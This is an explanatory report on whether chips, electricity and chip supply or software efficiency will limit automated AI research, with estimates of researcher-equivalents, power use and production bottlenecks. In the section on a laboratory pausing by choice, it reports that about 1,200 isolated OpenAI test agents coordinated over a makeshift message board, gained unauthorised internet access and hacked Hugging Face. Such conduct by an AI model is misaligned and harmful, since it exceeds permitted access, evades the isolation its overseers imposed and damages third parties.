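# Would chips and electricity limit AI research before software improvements do?

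## What it would mean for chips or power to limit AI research

AI systems that do research run on specialised chips in data centres, the largest of which draw as much electricity as a city. Until recently, these systems only helped human researchers with small tasks. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports that AI carried out 26% of its research and development work by itself in August 2026, up from 1% in March, with people supervising only in broad terms. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites the company's figure in a review of how far this automation has gone.

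If machines take over most of the work, the number of scientists will no longer determine how much research gets done. Some people think chips, electricity and buildings would then set the limit, while others think better software would let the same hardware do ever more research. The two sides often mean different things by "limit", and defining the word resolves part of the disagreement. Most of the evidence is about AI research, which is the work AI companies know best and can automate soonest.

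### What an AI researcher consumes

The research agents of 2026 use large language models, programs that read and write text in small pieces called tokens. A laboratory gives the model a task, along with code and earlier results. The chips process that input in one go, then produce the answer token by token. Each token takes about two arithmetic operations for every weight in use (weights are the numbers set by training), and the chips must also fetch the weights from memory. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, works through these requirements for Kimi K2.6, an open model whose trillion weights fill about 500 gigabytes. Once the agent has an idea, it writes code, runs a test, reads the result and tries again. The test often involves training a smaller model, which takes additional chips.

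Compute is computing capacity. Researchers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, or in equivalents of a standard AI chip such as Nvidia's H100. AI companies use training compute to create models, inference compute to run finished ones, and experimental compute to test ideas in AI research. An automated researcher needs all three kinds, since it must be trained, it must run, and it must test its ideas.

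The final training run, which produces the released model, accounts for a minority of what AI companies spend on compute for research and development. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put its share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, and at 12.3% and 22.6% for the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, generating artificial training data, and models that were never released. The final run's share of the actual computation is probably larger than its share of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often than a final run does.

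Customers also use inference compute, so they compete with research for it. For that reason, Lennart Heim, a co-founder of Epoch AI, told Scientific American in *What is the AI compute crunch* that he would rather divide compute into research and serving than into training and inference. He cited reports that about 60% goes to research. Running an automated researcher counts as inference under the usual technical split and as research under Heim's. So far, there are only forecasts of how much of the research share it would take. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that a leading AI company would use 5–10% of its compute to run AI researchers and 35% for their experiments. If that is anywhere near right, the company would run short of chips for testing ideas before it ran short of chips for generating them.

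### Power and energy

Power is the rate at which a machine uses energy, measured in watts. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts. Energy is power multiplied by time. A terawatt-hour (TWh) is a trillion watt-hours, so a data centre that draws 1 GW all year uses 8.76 TWh.

Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use* reports that, as of mid-2026, the world's AI computing draws tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York state at its peak. It also reports that a 100-word prompt to a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours, less than a microwave oven uses in ten seconds. According to the International Energy Agency's *Understanding the energy-AI nexus*, an AI data centre of 100 megawatts or more uses as much electricity in a year as 100,000 households, which works out to an average of one kilowatt per household.

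Converting gigawatts to terawatt-hours requires an assumption about how heavily the machines are used. Our World in Data compares two published series for data centre electricity use and finds that they differ widely, probably for this kind of reason. S&P starts from installed capacity and assumes how often it runs, whereas the International Energy Agency tries to estimate the consumption of equipment and cooling more directly.

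The distinction matters because a region can have plenty of terawatt-hours and no gigawatts to spare. Sampsa Samila of IESE Business School says in Live Science's *Computing power is no longer the AI bottleneck* that the world has enough energy overall but lacks "reliable, firm capacity at the right place and the right time". Grids and data centres both need enough capacity for their busiest hour. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) adds that training causes short spikes far above average consumption, so operators must size a site for its peak and leave part of its connection unused. According to a figure Ostrovsky gives, if data centres cut their annual energy use by just 0.25%, all of it at peak times, they would free 76 GW of capacity on the US grid.

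### An accounting identity

The amount of research that AI systems do breaks down into three factors:

AI research done = physical compute × work per unit of compute × research value of that work

Physical compute is the stock of chips in use. Software efficiency is how much work of a given quality one unit of compute yields on the same hardware. Effective compute is the product of the two. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) measures it in researcher-equivalents, each of which is the amount of AI work that matches the work of one full-time human researcher.

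The last factor accounts for the possibility that a large amount of work may have little value. Agents can duplicate one another's efforts or lack the ability a problem requires. Tadepalli objects that standard growth models imply that enough first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He finds that implausible.

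The identity is true by definition, like distance equals speed times time, so it doesn't support either side, but it shows where a claimed limit would have to act. Because the factors multiply, none of them caps another. If software efficiency doubles, research doubles, whether the laboratory has a thousand chips or a million. Current data show something similar. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw compute grew 2.6-fold. Software may not account for all of the remaining factor of about 1.8, because newer chips also have faster memory, which isn't included in a count of arithmetic operations.

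When a process must combine inputs in fixed proportions, the input in shortest supply relative to need limits output. A workshop with 100 bicycle frames and 150 wheels can build 75 bicycles, and more frames will not help. AI chips have a version of this problem. In Epoch AI's model of a rack of 72 Nvidia chips answering requests of moderate length, memory speed limits output up to about 870 simultaneous users, and arithmetic speed limits it beyond that. With fewer users, faster arithmetic would not increase output. World capacity for arithmetic grows 3.4-fold a year and memory speed 4.1-fold, so in the long run arithmetic, which grows more slowly, sets the limit. Software partly determines the proportions needed. Programmers can let a small model draft several tokens for the large model to check in a single pass, which raises the same rack's output by a factor of 1.6 to 2.

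Most inputs fall somewhere between these extremes. Economists measure where with the elasticity of substitution, which is near zero when adding more of one input achieves almost nothing without more of the other. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this elasticity for AI research using two models. In the first, compute and research labour were strong substitutes. In the second, which allowed for experiments that grow along with the largest AI models, the estimated elasticity was about zero.

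That second result shows that an identity that multiplies its terms can still hold when research needs ideas and experiments in a fixed proportion. Suppose every useful idea needs an experiment of a certain size, and a laboratory improves its software until its AI researchers produce ten times as many ideas, with no more compute for experiments. Work per unit of compute rises tenfold, but the average research value of each piece of work falls to about a tenth, so the laboratory learns hardly more than before.

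### Three meanings of "bind"

Economists call an input a binding constraint if more of it, with everything else unchanged, would raise output now. In arguments about AI, people may also use "binding" to make a stronger claim, either that the input accounts for most of a slowdown in growth or that it sets a final ceiling.

A hypothetical laboratory shows how much these can differ. It uses all its chips for research, and the research value of the work stays the same throughout.

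| Year | Chips | Researcher-equivalents per chip | Research done | Growth over the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | – |
| 2 | 2,000 | 10 | 20,000 | 20-fold |
| 3 | 2,000 | 100 | 200,000 | 10-fold |

In year 3 the laboratory gets no new chips, but its output still grows tenfold, entirely through software. Chips limit output in the economist's sense that having more of them would increase it. An extra 10% would add 20,000 researcher-equivalents, twenty times the laboratory's entire output in year 1. An engineer there could therefore truthfully report a severe chip shortage during the laboratory's most productive year so far.

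Chips also account for the entire slowdown from 20-fold to 10-fold growth. But if software efficiency had only doubled in year 3, growth would have dropped from 20-fold to twofold. The halt in chip purchases would explain a factor of two in that drop, and weaker software progress a factor of five. So evidence that chip supply has slowed is not enough to show that chips are the main limit on research. Epoch AI finds that the computing power the world adds each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, against roughly sixfold in 2023, but this does not measure whether research has slowed too.

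A shortage may also only delay advanced AI. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats power, cooling and buildings as a limit on which capabilities a company can deploy, and this limit expands as fast as new facilities are built. In that model, the limit delays advanced AI but doesn't weaken the feedback from AI to better software.

Nothing in the invented laboratory suggests a ceiling. Chips would set one only if both the chip stock and software efficiency stopped growing, and physics leaves a lot of room for improvement. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) puts current practice about 19 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) short of the Landauer limit, the least energy that physics allows for erasing one bit of information. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that chip technology can improve by only about six orders of magnitude before reaching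 the same limit. These estimates are thirteen orders of magnitude apart, so they don't establish where the ceiling is, though both place it far above current practice. The answer also depends on what "limit" means. For example, *Photons = Tokens* identifies hardware deployment as the binding constraint in 2024, because the world produced about 125 tokens per person per day when the available energy would have allowed 44,500.

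### The argument for a physical limit, and the reply

The case that hardware will limit AI research needs four premises:

1. The amount of research that AI systems do depends on compute.
2. Compute can grow no faster than the supply of chips, electricity and buildings.
3. Those supplies will lag behind what AI developers want.
4. Software cannot make up the difference.

Hardly anyone disputes that AI research depends on compute. Heim explains in the Scientific American interview that manufacturers cannot simply scale up, because a partly empty chip factory ruins its owner, gas turbine makers have had a decade of flat demand, and memory producers lack factory space. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* calls energy the most immediate constraint and often the most limiting. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) describes companies trying to bypass slow grid connections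 altogether.

All this applies less strictly to a single company than to the world as a whole, because a company can increase its compute faster than world supply grows by taking a larger share of that supply. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Taking a larger share could give OpenAI a one-time gain of at most seven to ten times, at which point it would be using all of the world's AI compute.

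Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens grows about tenfold a year while the capacity to produce them grows 3.4-fold, which supports the claim that supply will lag. The demand figures are rough proxies and mostly reflect use by customers, which a company can ration in favour of its own research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judges that chip production is unlikely to stop the largest models from growing at current rates before 2030, provided that investment continues. Ostrovsky says American electricity supply will "probably" keep up, because energy costs little compared with the chips it powers.

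Far fewer people defend the last premise, which the conclusion depends on, and those who warn about electricity seldom claim it outright. Samila calls energy "necessary but not sufficient", and Jens Förderer of the University of Mannheim expects the real limits to be data, new model designs and advances in reasoning. Ostrovsky observes that larger models and more customers have so far outweighed the savings from efficiency. That explains why electricity use is rising, but research output could be rising too. The best support for the premise comes from Whitfill and Wu's second model, in which AI labour achieves little without proportionally larger experiments.

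Critics of this argument accept most of the first three premises and dispute the fourth. Chan and colleagues, among them Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, make the most careful version of their case. They argue that AI systems that do research find ways to make AI systems more efficient and more capable. The improved systems can start work on the same chips almost at once, whereas better hardware takes years of manufacturing and construction. Each round of improvements enlarges the automated workforce for the next. Whether the rounds speed up or fade depends on the returns to research effort, roughly how many doublings of software efficiency each doubling of cumulative research produces. If that number stays above one and nothing else gets in the way, progress accelerates on a fixed stock of chips, a process known as a software-driven intelligence explosion.

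Its proponents do not present this as settled. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute as a bottleneck mixed. Forethought gives about even odds that the software loop alone could sustain acceleration, and Tadepalli finds an explosion in 49% of his simulations, with chips and human researchers held constant. His model covers only the compute that runs AI researchers and deliberately leaves out any shortage of compute for experiments or training, which is the danger Whitfill and Wu describe.

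Tadepalli's model also shows why the two camps can misunderstand each other. In the model, more chips would raise research output at every moment, so chips are always a binding constraint in the economist's sense. But in about half of the simulations, progress accelerates without any new chips.

### A laboratory that stops by choice

A company can have chips, electricity and efficient software and still stop training because it does not trust its own safeguards. OpenAI chose to pause training in 2026. Earlier that year, as Chan and colleagues recount, it had set roughly 1,200 agents to work on cybersecurity tests, isolated from one another. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised internet access and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

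During such a pause, neither a thousand more chips nor a tenfold gain in software efficiency would advance the stopped training. The constraint would be the company's decision to pause because it lacks safeguards it considers good enough.

Physical compute in the identity must mean compute in use, since idle chips do no research. The test also has to apply to one activity at a time. A pause in training may free chips for experiments or customers, and the shortage of compute for those uses can persist or ease while training waits. Someone who later sees that progress slowed during the pause, and knows that chips were scarce then, could easily blame the shortage instead of the pause.

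## How much research existing computers could support

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough chips to run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, assuming AI systems that match human experts and need no more compute to run than today's systems. Denain, Ho and Sevilla published the method behind this estimate in October 2025 in Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*. They put the combined staff of the leading AI companies at around 10,000.

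The estimate is a single division:

researcher-equivalents = tokens generated per day ÷ tokens per researcher-day

A token is typically three or four characters of English text, and a researcher-day is the work one human researcher does in eight hours. Chan and colleagues divide 10 trillion tokens a day by 500,000 tokens per researcher-day to get 20 million researcher-days of work per day. They allow the 500,000 figure to be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, so their range runs from 2 million to 200 million.

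### Where the two numbers come from

Epoch AI estimates how many tokens OpenAI processes a day in two ways, one of which starts from the hardware. Press reports suggest that OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2025 and used 44% of them, about 480,000, to run models. Chips running a model reach only 5–30% of their top arithmetic speed, so these could do about 10^25 operations a day. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, probably needed 100–600 billion operations per token. Dividing the daily operations by the operations per token gives 10–100 trillion tokens a day.

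The other approach starts from usage. ChatGPT handled about 4 billion messages a day. If the average message was 4,000 tokens long, and outside developers' programs added another 25%, OpenAI generated 20 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI combines the two approaches into a median of 19 trillion a day. As a check, it cites Google's figure of 980 trillion tokens a month, but that counts tokens "processed", which may include input as well as output.

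The usage figure counts tokens that were already going to customers, so OpenAI could have run 20 million AI researchers only by turning away most of its users.

The number of tokens in a researcher-day is harder to estimate because nobody has measured it directly. The table applies three substitute estimates to Epoch AI's figure of 19 trillion tokens.

| Basis for a researcher-day | Tokens | Researcher-equivalents |
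|---|---|---|
| Human thinking speed, 380 words a minute for eight hours | 240,000 | 80 million |
| AI output in research tests lasting up to eight hours | 500,000 | 38 million |
| AI output on software tasks that take a human an hour, times eight | 0.8–8 million | 2.4–24 million |

Epoch AI combines the first and third rows and gets a median of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Chan and colleagues use the second row, which comes from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks built by the testing organisation METR.

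The RE-Bench figure counts the tokens the models wrote, even if they didn't finish a day's worth of research. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the best systems in early 2025 matched human experts on RE-Bench only when both had up to about four hours. With longer limits, a day's worth of tokens produced less than an expert did in a day.

Other units give very different answers. If a human brain performs 10^15 operations a second, as some earlier estimates assumed, the same OpenAI chips would match only about 100,000 people. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) finds only 6.8 million "AI workers" worldwide in early 2026. One of its methods estimates how many AI workers the industry's revenue would pay for, assuming each generates 57.6 million tokens a month. That is nearly 3 million per working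 day, about six times the figure Chan and colleagues use.

### From tokens to watts

Spread over 24 hours, 500,000 tokens a day is 5.8 tokens a second. If each token takes *e* joules, a researcher-equivalent draws 5.8 × *e* watts on average. *Photons = Tokens* puts the energy at 0.0001–0.002 watt-hours per output token, depending on the size of the model. That is 0.36–7.2 joules, with a mid-range value of 1.8 joules.

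| Energy per output token | Power per researcher-equivalent | Researcher-equivalents per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36 joules | 2.1 watts | 480 million |
| 1 joule | 5.8 watts | 170 million |
| 1.8 joules | 10 watts | 96 million |
| 7.2 joules | 42 watts | 24 million |
| 10 joules | 58 watts | 17 million |

It isn't clear how much of the energy used for cooling and for reading input these figures include. *Photons = Tokens* lists cooling and power conversion among the reasons real chips use more energy than the theoretical minimum, which suggests that its range includes them, but it gives no separate amount for either. It also gives its energy figures per output token, although agents read far more tokens than they write.

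At each step of a task, an agent's software sends the model the whole record of the task so far. As a result, about 97% of all tokens in *CFAgentBench* (2026), a construction finance test, are input. In *RecreationWorld* (2026), which gives agents long computer tasks, average input ranges from 23 million to 259 million tokens per attempt. *EpiBench* (2026), which tests agents on research workflows, shows a similar pattern, with tens of millions of input tokens and millions of output tokens.

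Much of that input takes little computation because the system stores its results for text it has already read. *RecreationWorld* assumes, for its cost estimates, that 90% of input comes from this store. With input at 97% of all tokens, an agent reads about three new tokens for every token it writes, so it does roughly four times as much arithmetic as writing alone would require. Energy use probably rises by less than that, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory when they write.

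OpenAI's totals can be used to estimate energy per output token with reading, cooling and idle time included. If each of the 480,000 H100-equivalents draws 1–1.5 kilowatts, counting its share of the server and cooling, then producing 19 trillion tokens a day takes 2.2–3.3 joules per output token. At that rate, a researcher-equivalent draws 13–19 watts, and a gigawatt supports 50–80 million. This check isn't fully independent, because the token figure comes partly from the chip count. It also mostly reflects chatbot use, and agents read more.

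Casey Milkweed, in *Compute as People*, gets a much higher figure by converting the prices of AI services into chip time. On tasks that models can already do, half an hour on an H100 replaces about an hour of expert labour. If the chip draws one kilowatt, an eight-hour day of expert work takes 4 kilowatt-hours, or about 170 watts averaged over 24 hours. A gigawatt would then support 6 million researcher-equivalents. That number may be too low, because prices include the seller's profit.

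Even at the high end of both published ranges, 8 million tokens a day and 7.2 joules per token, a researcher-equivalent draws about 670 watts, so one gigawatt could run about 1.5 million of them. The world's AI computing already draws tens of gigawatts. At the mid-range value, with industrial electricity at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, a researcher-equivalent uses less than two cents' worth of electricity a day. Electricity is very unlikely to limit how many AI researchers can run, although it could still limit how many chips are available for their experiments and for training their successors.

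### Tokens produced and tokens the energy would allow

In *Photons = Tokens*, Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov argue that hardware was the limit in 2024 by comparing the 125 tokens produced per person per day with the 44,500 that the energy would have allowed. The way they calculate the larger number undermines their argument.

The calculation starts from the 65 terawatt-hours that American AI computing used in 2024, the midpoint of a published range. At 0.0005 watt-hours per token, this would produce 1.3 × 10^17 tokens a year, or 44,500 a day for each person on Earth. Installed machines had already used that electricity, so a lack of machines can't explain why it yielded about 350 times fewer tokens than expected.

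Training explains part of the gap, since Litowitz and colleagues say it takes 30–40% of AI electricity. The rest probably comes from their assumption that actual output was a trillion tokens a day worldwide in mid-2024. They also cite an estimate of 10–100 trillion a day for mid-2025. If the trillion-a-day figure were right and all the electricity went into those tokens, each would have taken about 640 joules, some 200 times what OpenAI's totals suggest. Much of the electricity may also have run AI systems that don't produce text.

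Their projection for 2028 is a better guide to the future supply of AI researchers. If American AI computing uses 326 terawatt-hours that year, the top of the range they cite, and efficiency stays at its 2024 level, it could generate 1.8 × 10^15 tokens a day. At 500,000 tokens per researcher-day, that is equivalent to 3.6 billion researchers, if no computing is used for training, experiments or customers. Using only 1% of the computing this way would still provide the equivalent of 36 million researchers.

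Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, also doubts that compute will be the main constraint. He makes separate estimates, from likely demand and from trends in chips, of how many AI systems will have traits such as stable goals and personality. He thinks there could be hundreds of millions by the early 2030s and calls compute "unlikely to be a hard limit". But most of the systems he has in mind are virtual friends, assistants and game characters, which may need much less compute than an AI system that does research.

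### What the count leaves out

Chan and colleagues state their main assumption, that an expert-level system will need about as much computation to run as a current one. But a more capable model could use more weights for each token, or write ten times as much before reaching an answer. Either change would reduce the number of researchers in proportion. If each increased the computation tenfold, the number would fall from 20 million to 200,000, which is still 20 times the staff of the leading companies.

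The count also assumes that enough weak researchers can equal a few strong ones. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and Chan and colleagues doubt it. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the strongest player in the world, beat "the world", a team in which tens of thousands of people analysed and voted on moves suggested by four world-class players.

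Researchers also duplicate one another's work, so MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that multiplying research effort by 100 speeds research up only about 30-fold. In their formula, speed rises with effort to the power 0.75, so a 2,000-fold increase from 10,000 researchers to 20 million would speed research up about 300-fold. They also cite work by Ekerdt and Wu suggesting that about half of this apparent loss of efficiency arises because the most able people become researchers first. Copies of one AI system don't differ in ability, so for them the loss could be smaller.

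Finally, AI agents doing research need computing power to run experiments as well as to generate tokens. *ResearchGym* (2026), which sets agents real AI research problems, puts the cost of a complete run at over $300 for the models and about $360 for the chip on which the agents test their ideas. Even these small experiments, which fit on one chip, cost about as much as the AI that designs them.

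### Agents at work in 2026

The number of AI agents doing research today is far below these estimates. Anthropic said that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026 on its most-used internal platform (Mint, *AI's role in building AI surging?*). Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* gives the figure as "over 30,000".

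Agents can work around the clock, and one that wrote 58 tokens a second without a break would count as ten researcher-equivalents in Chan and colleagues' terms. At that rate, Anthropic's 30,000 agents would equal 300,000 researcher-equivalents, about 1.5% of the 20 million estimated for OpenAI. They probably write more slowly, because agents also read, run code and wait for results. According to Mint, Anthropic's monitoring analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August. If all of those decisions came from these agents, each agent made about one every 80 seconds.

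The gap doesn't show that Anthropic lacks chips, because an agent count can't separate that from other possible causes. Anthropic and OpenAI have different amounts of compute, and both sell customers most kinds of access to their models. Current agents also still need people to direct them and check their work, which limits how many a company can usefully run. The estimates of millions describe what the hardware could run, and no company is known to be running close to that many agents for research.

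The cost of actual AI research also differs from what the token count implies. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that in April 2026, Anthropic gave nine agents an open problem in AI safety and let them propose ideas, run experiments and share results. They worked for 800 hours in total, used about $18,000 of compute, and closed 97% of the performance gap in the task. Two human researchers had closed 23% in a week.

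That is $22.50 per agent-hour, or $180 for eight hours. At $10 per million output tokens, the price Epoch AI uses for GPT-5, the 500,000 tokens of a researcher-day cost $5. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because an agent may do more or less than a human in eight hours and newer models may cost more. But a 36-fold difference suggests that written tokens are a small part of the cost, and that much of the rest is spent on reading and experiments. If so, a company that planned its hardware from the token count alone could support far fewer researchers than it expected.

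### How fast the number could grow

MacAskill and Moorhouse project that "AI research effort", measured in researcher-equivalents, would grow at least 25-fold a year at current rates once AI matches human researchers. They get this figure by multiplying two factors.

The first is physical compute for running models, which they estimate grows 2.5-fold a year. The second is the cost of running a model of fixed ability, which falls about tenfold a year. In late 2022 GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens, and less than three years later a better model cost about $0.04. A newer estimate in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* is that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. Both cost estimates are based on prices, so they reflect cheaper chips and lower profit margins as well as better software.

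MacAskill and Moorhouse support the tenfold figure with a second argument. Each year, training compute grows 4.5-fold and training methods become three times as efficient, so effective training compute grows more than tenfold. They assume that doubling effective training compute halves the cost of running a model of the same ability. A footnote in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives two conflicting results. Experiments with a simple board game roughly support the assumption, but work on language models implies that halving the running cost takes four times the effective training compute. In that case, a tenfold gain in effective training compute would make models only about three times cheaper to run, and research effort would grow about eightfold a year instead of 25-fold.

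Human research effort grows about 4% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse say AI research effort grows more than 600 times faster, based on comparing a yearly increase of 2,400% with one of 4%. Measured by how often each doubles, AI effort grows about 80 times faster.

They then consider a conservative and an aggressive case for the decade after AI matches human researchers. In the aggressive case, AI also speeds up its own software development.

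| Factor | Growth per year now | Conservative case | Aggressive case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4.5-fold | none | 2-fold |
| Efficiency of training methods | 3-fold | 2.5-fold | 5-fold |
| Compute for running models | 2.5-fold | 2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| AI research effort | at least 25-fold | 5-fold | 25-fold |
| Total increase over ten years | – | 10 million-fold | 100 trillion-fold |

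The conservative case matters most for the dispute about physical limits, because MacAskill and Moorhouse describe it as one in which compute stops growing. In fact, only training compute stops growing, while the compute that runs AI researchers still doubles every year and grows a thousandfold over the decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse's text also gives the total increase in this case as ten billion-fold, which is a thousand times the figure in their table. The table's figure is the one that follows from the factors.

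To find out what such growth would achieve, they use a standard economic model of research:

rate of technological progress = constant × (research effort)^0.75 ÷ (level of technology)^2.4

Making a century of progress in ten years requires ten times the normal rate. Reaching that rate at once takes about 21.5 times the research effort, since 21.5^0.75 is about 10. Because new ideas get harder to find as technology advances, maintaining the rate takes 40% more effort every year, or another 29-fold over the decade. The combined increase is about 600-fold. MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for experiments and equipment, and the conservative case is still a thousand times larger than that.

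The margin depends on how well researchers can work in parallel. In another footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse try a model in which each added researcher helps less because some steps must wait for others. Multiplying research effort by ten million then speeds up progress only about 13-fold, before accounting for ideas becoming harder to find, and they concede that "the case no longer seems clear".

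Their numbers can also be applied to a case they don't present, in which all compute stops growing. The remaining 2.5-fold yearly gain in efficiency would multiply research effort by about 10,000 over ten years. That just meets their stricter requirement, if software can keep improving at that pace without new chips. But if halving the compute needed to run a model takes four times the effective training compute, as the work on language models implies, research effort grows only about a hundredfold, a sixth of what the model requires even when experiments need no compute.

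## Chip production

A complete halt in compute growth is an extreme case. Epoch AI estimates that the combined computing power of the world's AI chips tripled in 2025. Keeping up that pace requires new factories, which only a handful of companies know how to build and run.

### From silicon to a finished chip

Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design most AI chips, but other companies make them. The design work takes a year or longer, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, by the think tank IAPS. The designer then sends the manufacturer a detailed plan of the chip's layout, and production goes through four steps:

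1. Suppliers grow silicon in furnaces and slice it into polished discs called wafers, typically 30 centimetres across. The silicon must be extremely pure, because defects ruin chips.
2. The Taiwanese company TSMC prints circuits on the wafers with extreme ultraviolet light and cuts out the dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the printing machines, which can weigh 165 tons.
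3. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies that feed data to the processor at high speed.
4. TSMC mounts the processor and the memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Ordinary packaging cannot fit in enough connections between them.

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* describes chip production as growing only as fast as its slowest step. In a separate model of this process, Epoch AI assumes that TSMC makes the dies about 16 weeks before a chip ships and packages them about 8 weeks before. Under these assumptions, manufacturers could raise output in about four months if every step had spare capacity.

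Adding capacity takes much longer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the time to build a chip plant at three to five years. A plant approved at the end of 2026 would therefore produce its first wafers between late 2029 and late 2031. Most of the plants that will supply chips before then are already under construction. A plant can cost tens of billions of dollars (Fortune, 2026), which adds to the reluctance to expand that Heim described.

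Packaging has expanded faster. TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, but analysts' estimates used by Epoch AI put it at 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000–75,000 two years later, almost a fivefold increase.

| Step | Main suppliers | Share that went to the four largest AI chip designers, 2025 | Speed of expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge wafers | TSMC (about 90%) | 11–12% | three to five years for a new plant |
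| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | over 90% | several years for a new plant |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | over 90%, then 80–85% as capacity grew | almost fivefold in two years |

"Leading-edge" here means the 3- to 5-nanometre processes, the most advanced that AI chips used in 2025. Chipmakers used these processes to produce about 3.2–3.5 million wafers for that year's chips. Most of the wafers went to phones, personal computers and networking equipment.

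### The world's stock of AI compute

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. To get this number, Epoch AI divides each chip's top speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100 and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPU v7, for instance, counts as 2.3 H100s.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* states that most of its estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, and that some of the delivered chips it counts may still be waiting for a building or a power connection.

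The computing power added each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, a rate at which it doubles every nine months. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant. They may also reflect a gap between chip generations, because Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by July 2026.

If the stock tripled to 15 million H100-equivalents in 2025, about 10 million were added that year. If annual additions then grew 2.5-fold each year, they would reach 25 million in 2026 and about 62 million in 2027, bringing the total to roughly 40 million at the end of 2026 and 100 million at the end of 2027. AI 2027 also forecast 100 million for December 2027, but it started from about 10 million in March 2025, when the actual stock was probably smaller. Supply has therefore grown faster than the forecast assumed.

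### More chips and better chips

Compute can grow because companies buy more chips or because each chip is more powerful. Epoch AI's estimates of Nvidia's sales make it possible to separate the two.

| Quarter | Nvidia AI chips sold | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2022 | 221,000 | 74,000 | 0.33 |
| July–September 2023 | 400,000 | 343,000 | 0.86 |
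| July–September 2024 | 1,066,000 | 832,000 | 0.78 |

Between 2022 and 2023, the number of chips grew 1.8-fold and the computing power of the average chip grew 2.6-fold, as the H100 replaced an older model. The following year, all the growth came from selling more chips. The average chip became slightly weaker because a quarter of those sold were H20s, which Nvidia had slowed to comply with US rules on exports to China.

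In more recent data on Google's chips, total computing power grew because Google received both more chips and more powerful ones. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that shipments of TPUs by Broadcom, which supplies them to Google, rose about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, while their combined computing power doubled. The average chip was therefore about 20% more powerful.

Performance per chip has improved about 1.6-fold a year since 2015. If that continues, growing compute 2.5-fold a year would take about 1.6 times as many chips each year as the year before. But better chips also use more components. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, compared with 141 on the H200. The four largest chip designers increased their spending on components 2.4-fold, from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, while newly installed compute worldwide grew 2.7-fold. Each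 dollar spent on components therefore bought only slightly more compute than the year before.

Chips have become faster partly because developers learned to use less precise numbers, and halving the precision roughly doubles the speed. This source of improvement is also running out, because AI systems have already gone from 32 bits per number to 8 or 4.

### The scarcest part

Packaging was the main obstacle to AI chip production in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). The four largest chip designers were using nearly all of TSMC's packaging output. As TSMC expanded its packaging capacity, memory became the scarcest part, and in the second half of 2025 the same four companies bought almost all of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of component costs rose from 52% at the start of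 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025, while packaging's share fell from 19% to 15%.

Memory was still the scarcest part in late 2026. Samsung has sold all the HBM4, its newest generation of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), that it will make in 2027, according to the Russian news site CNews' *Тотальный дефицит памяти продолжится не менее двух лет* (2026). Ten large customers have signed long-term contracts that cover 60–70% of its capacity. CNews also reports SK Hynix's estimate that demand for HBM is about twice the available supply. *The AI Supply Crunch Is Here* says Nvidia reportedly bought most of its memory for 2026, and part of what it needs for 2027, well in advance. Such large purchases leave less memory for smaller chip designers.

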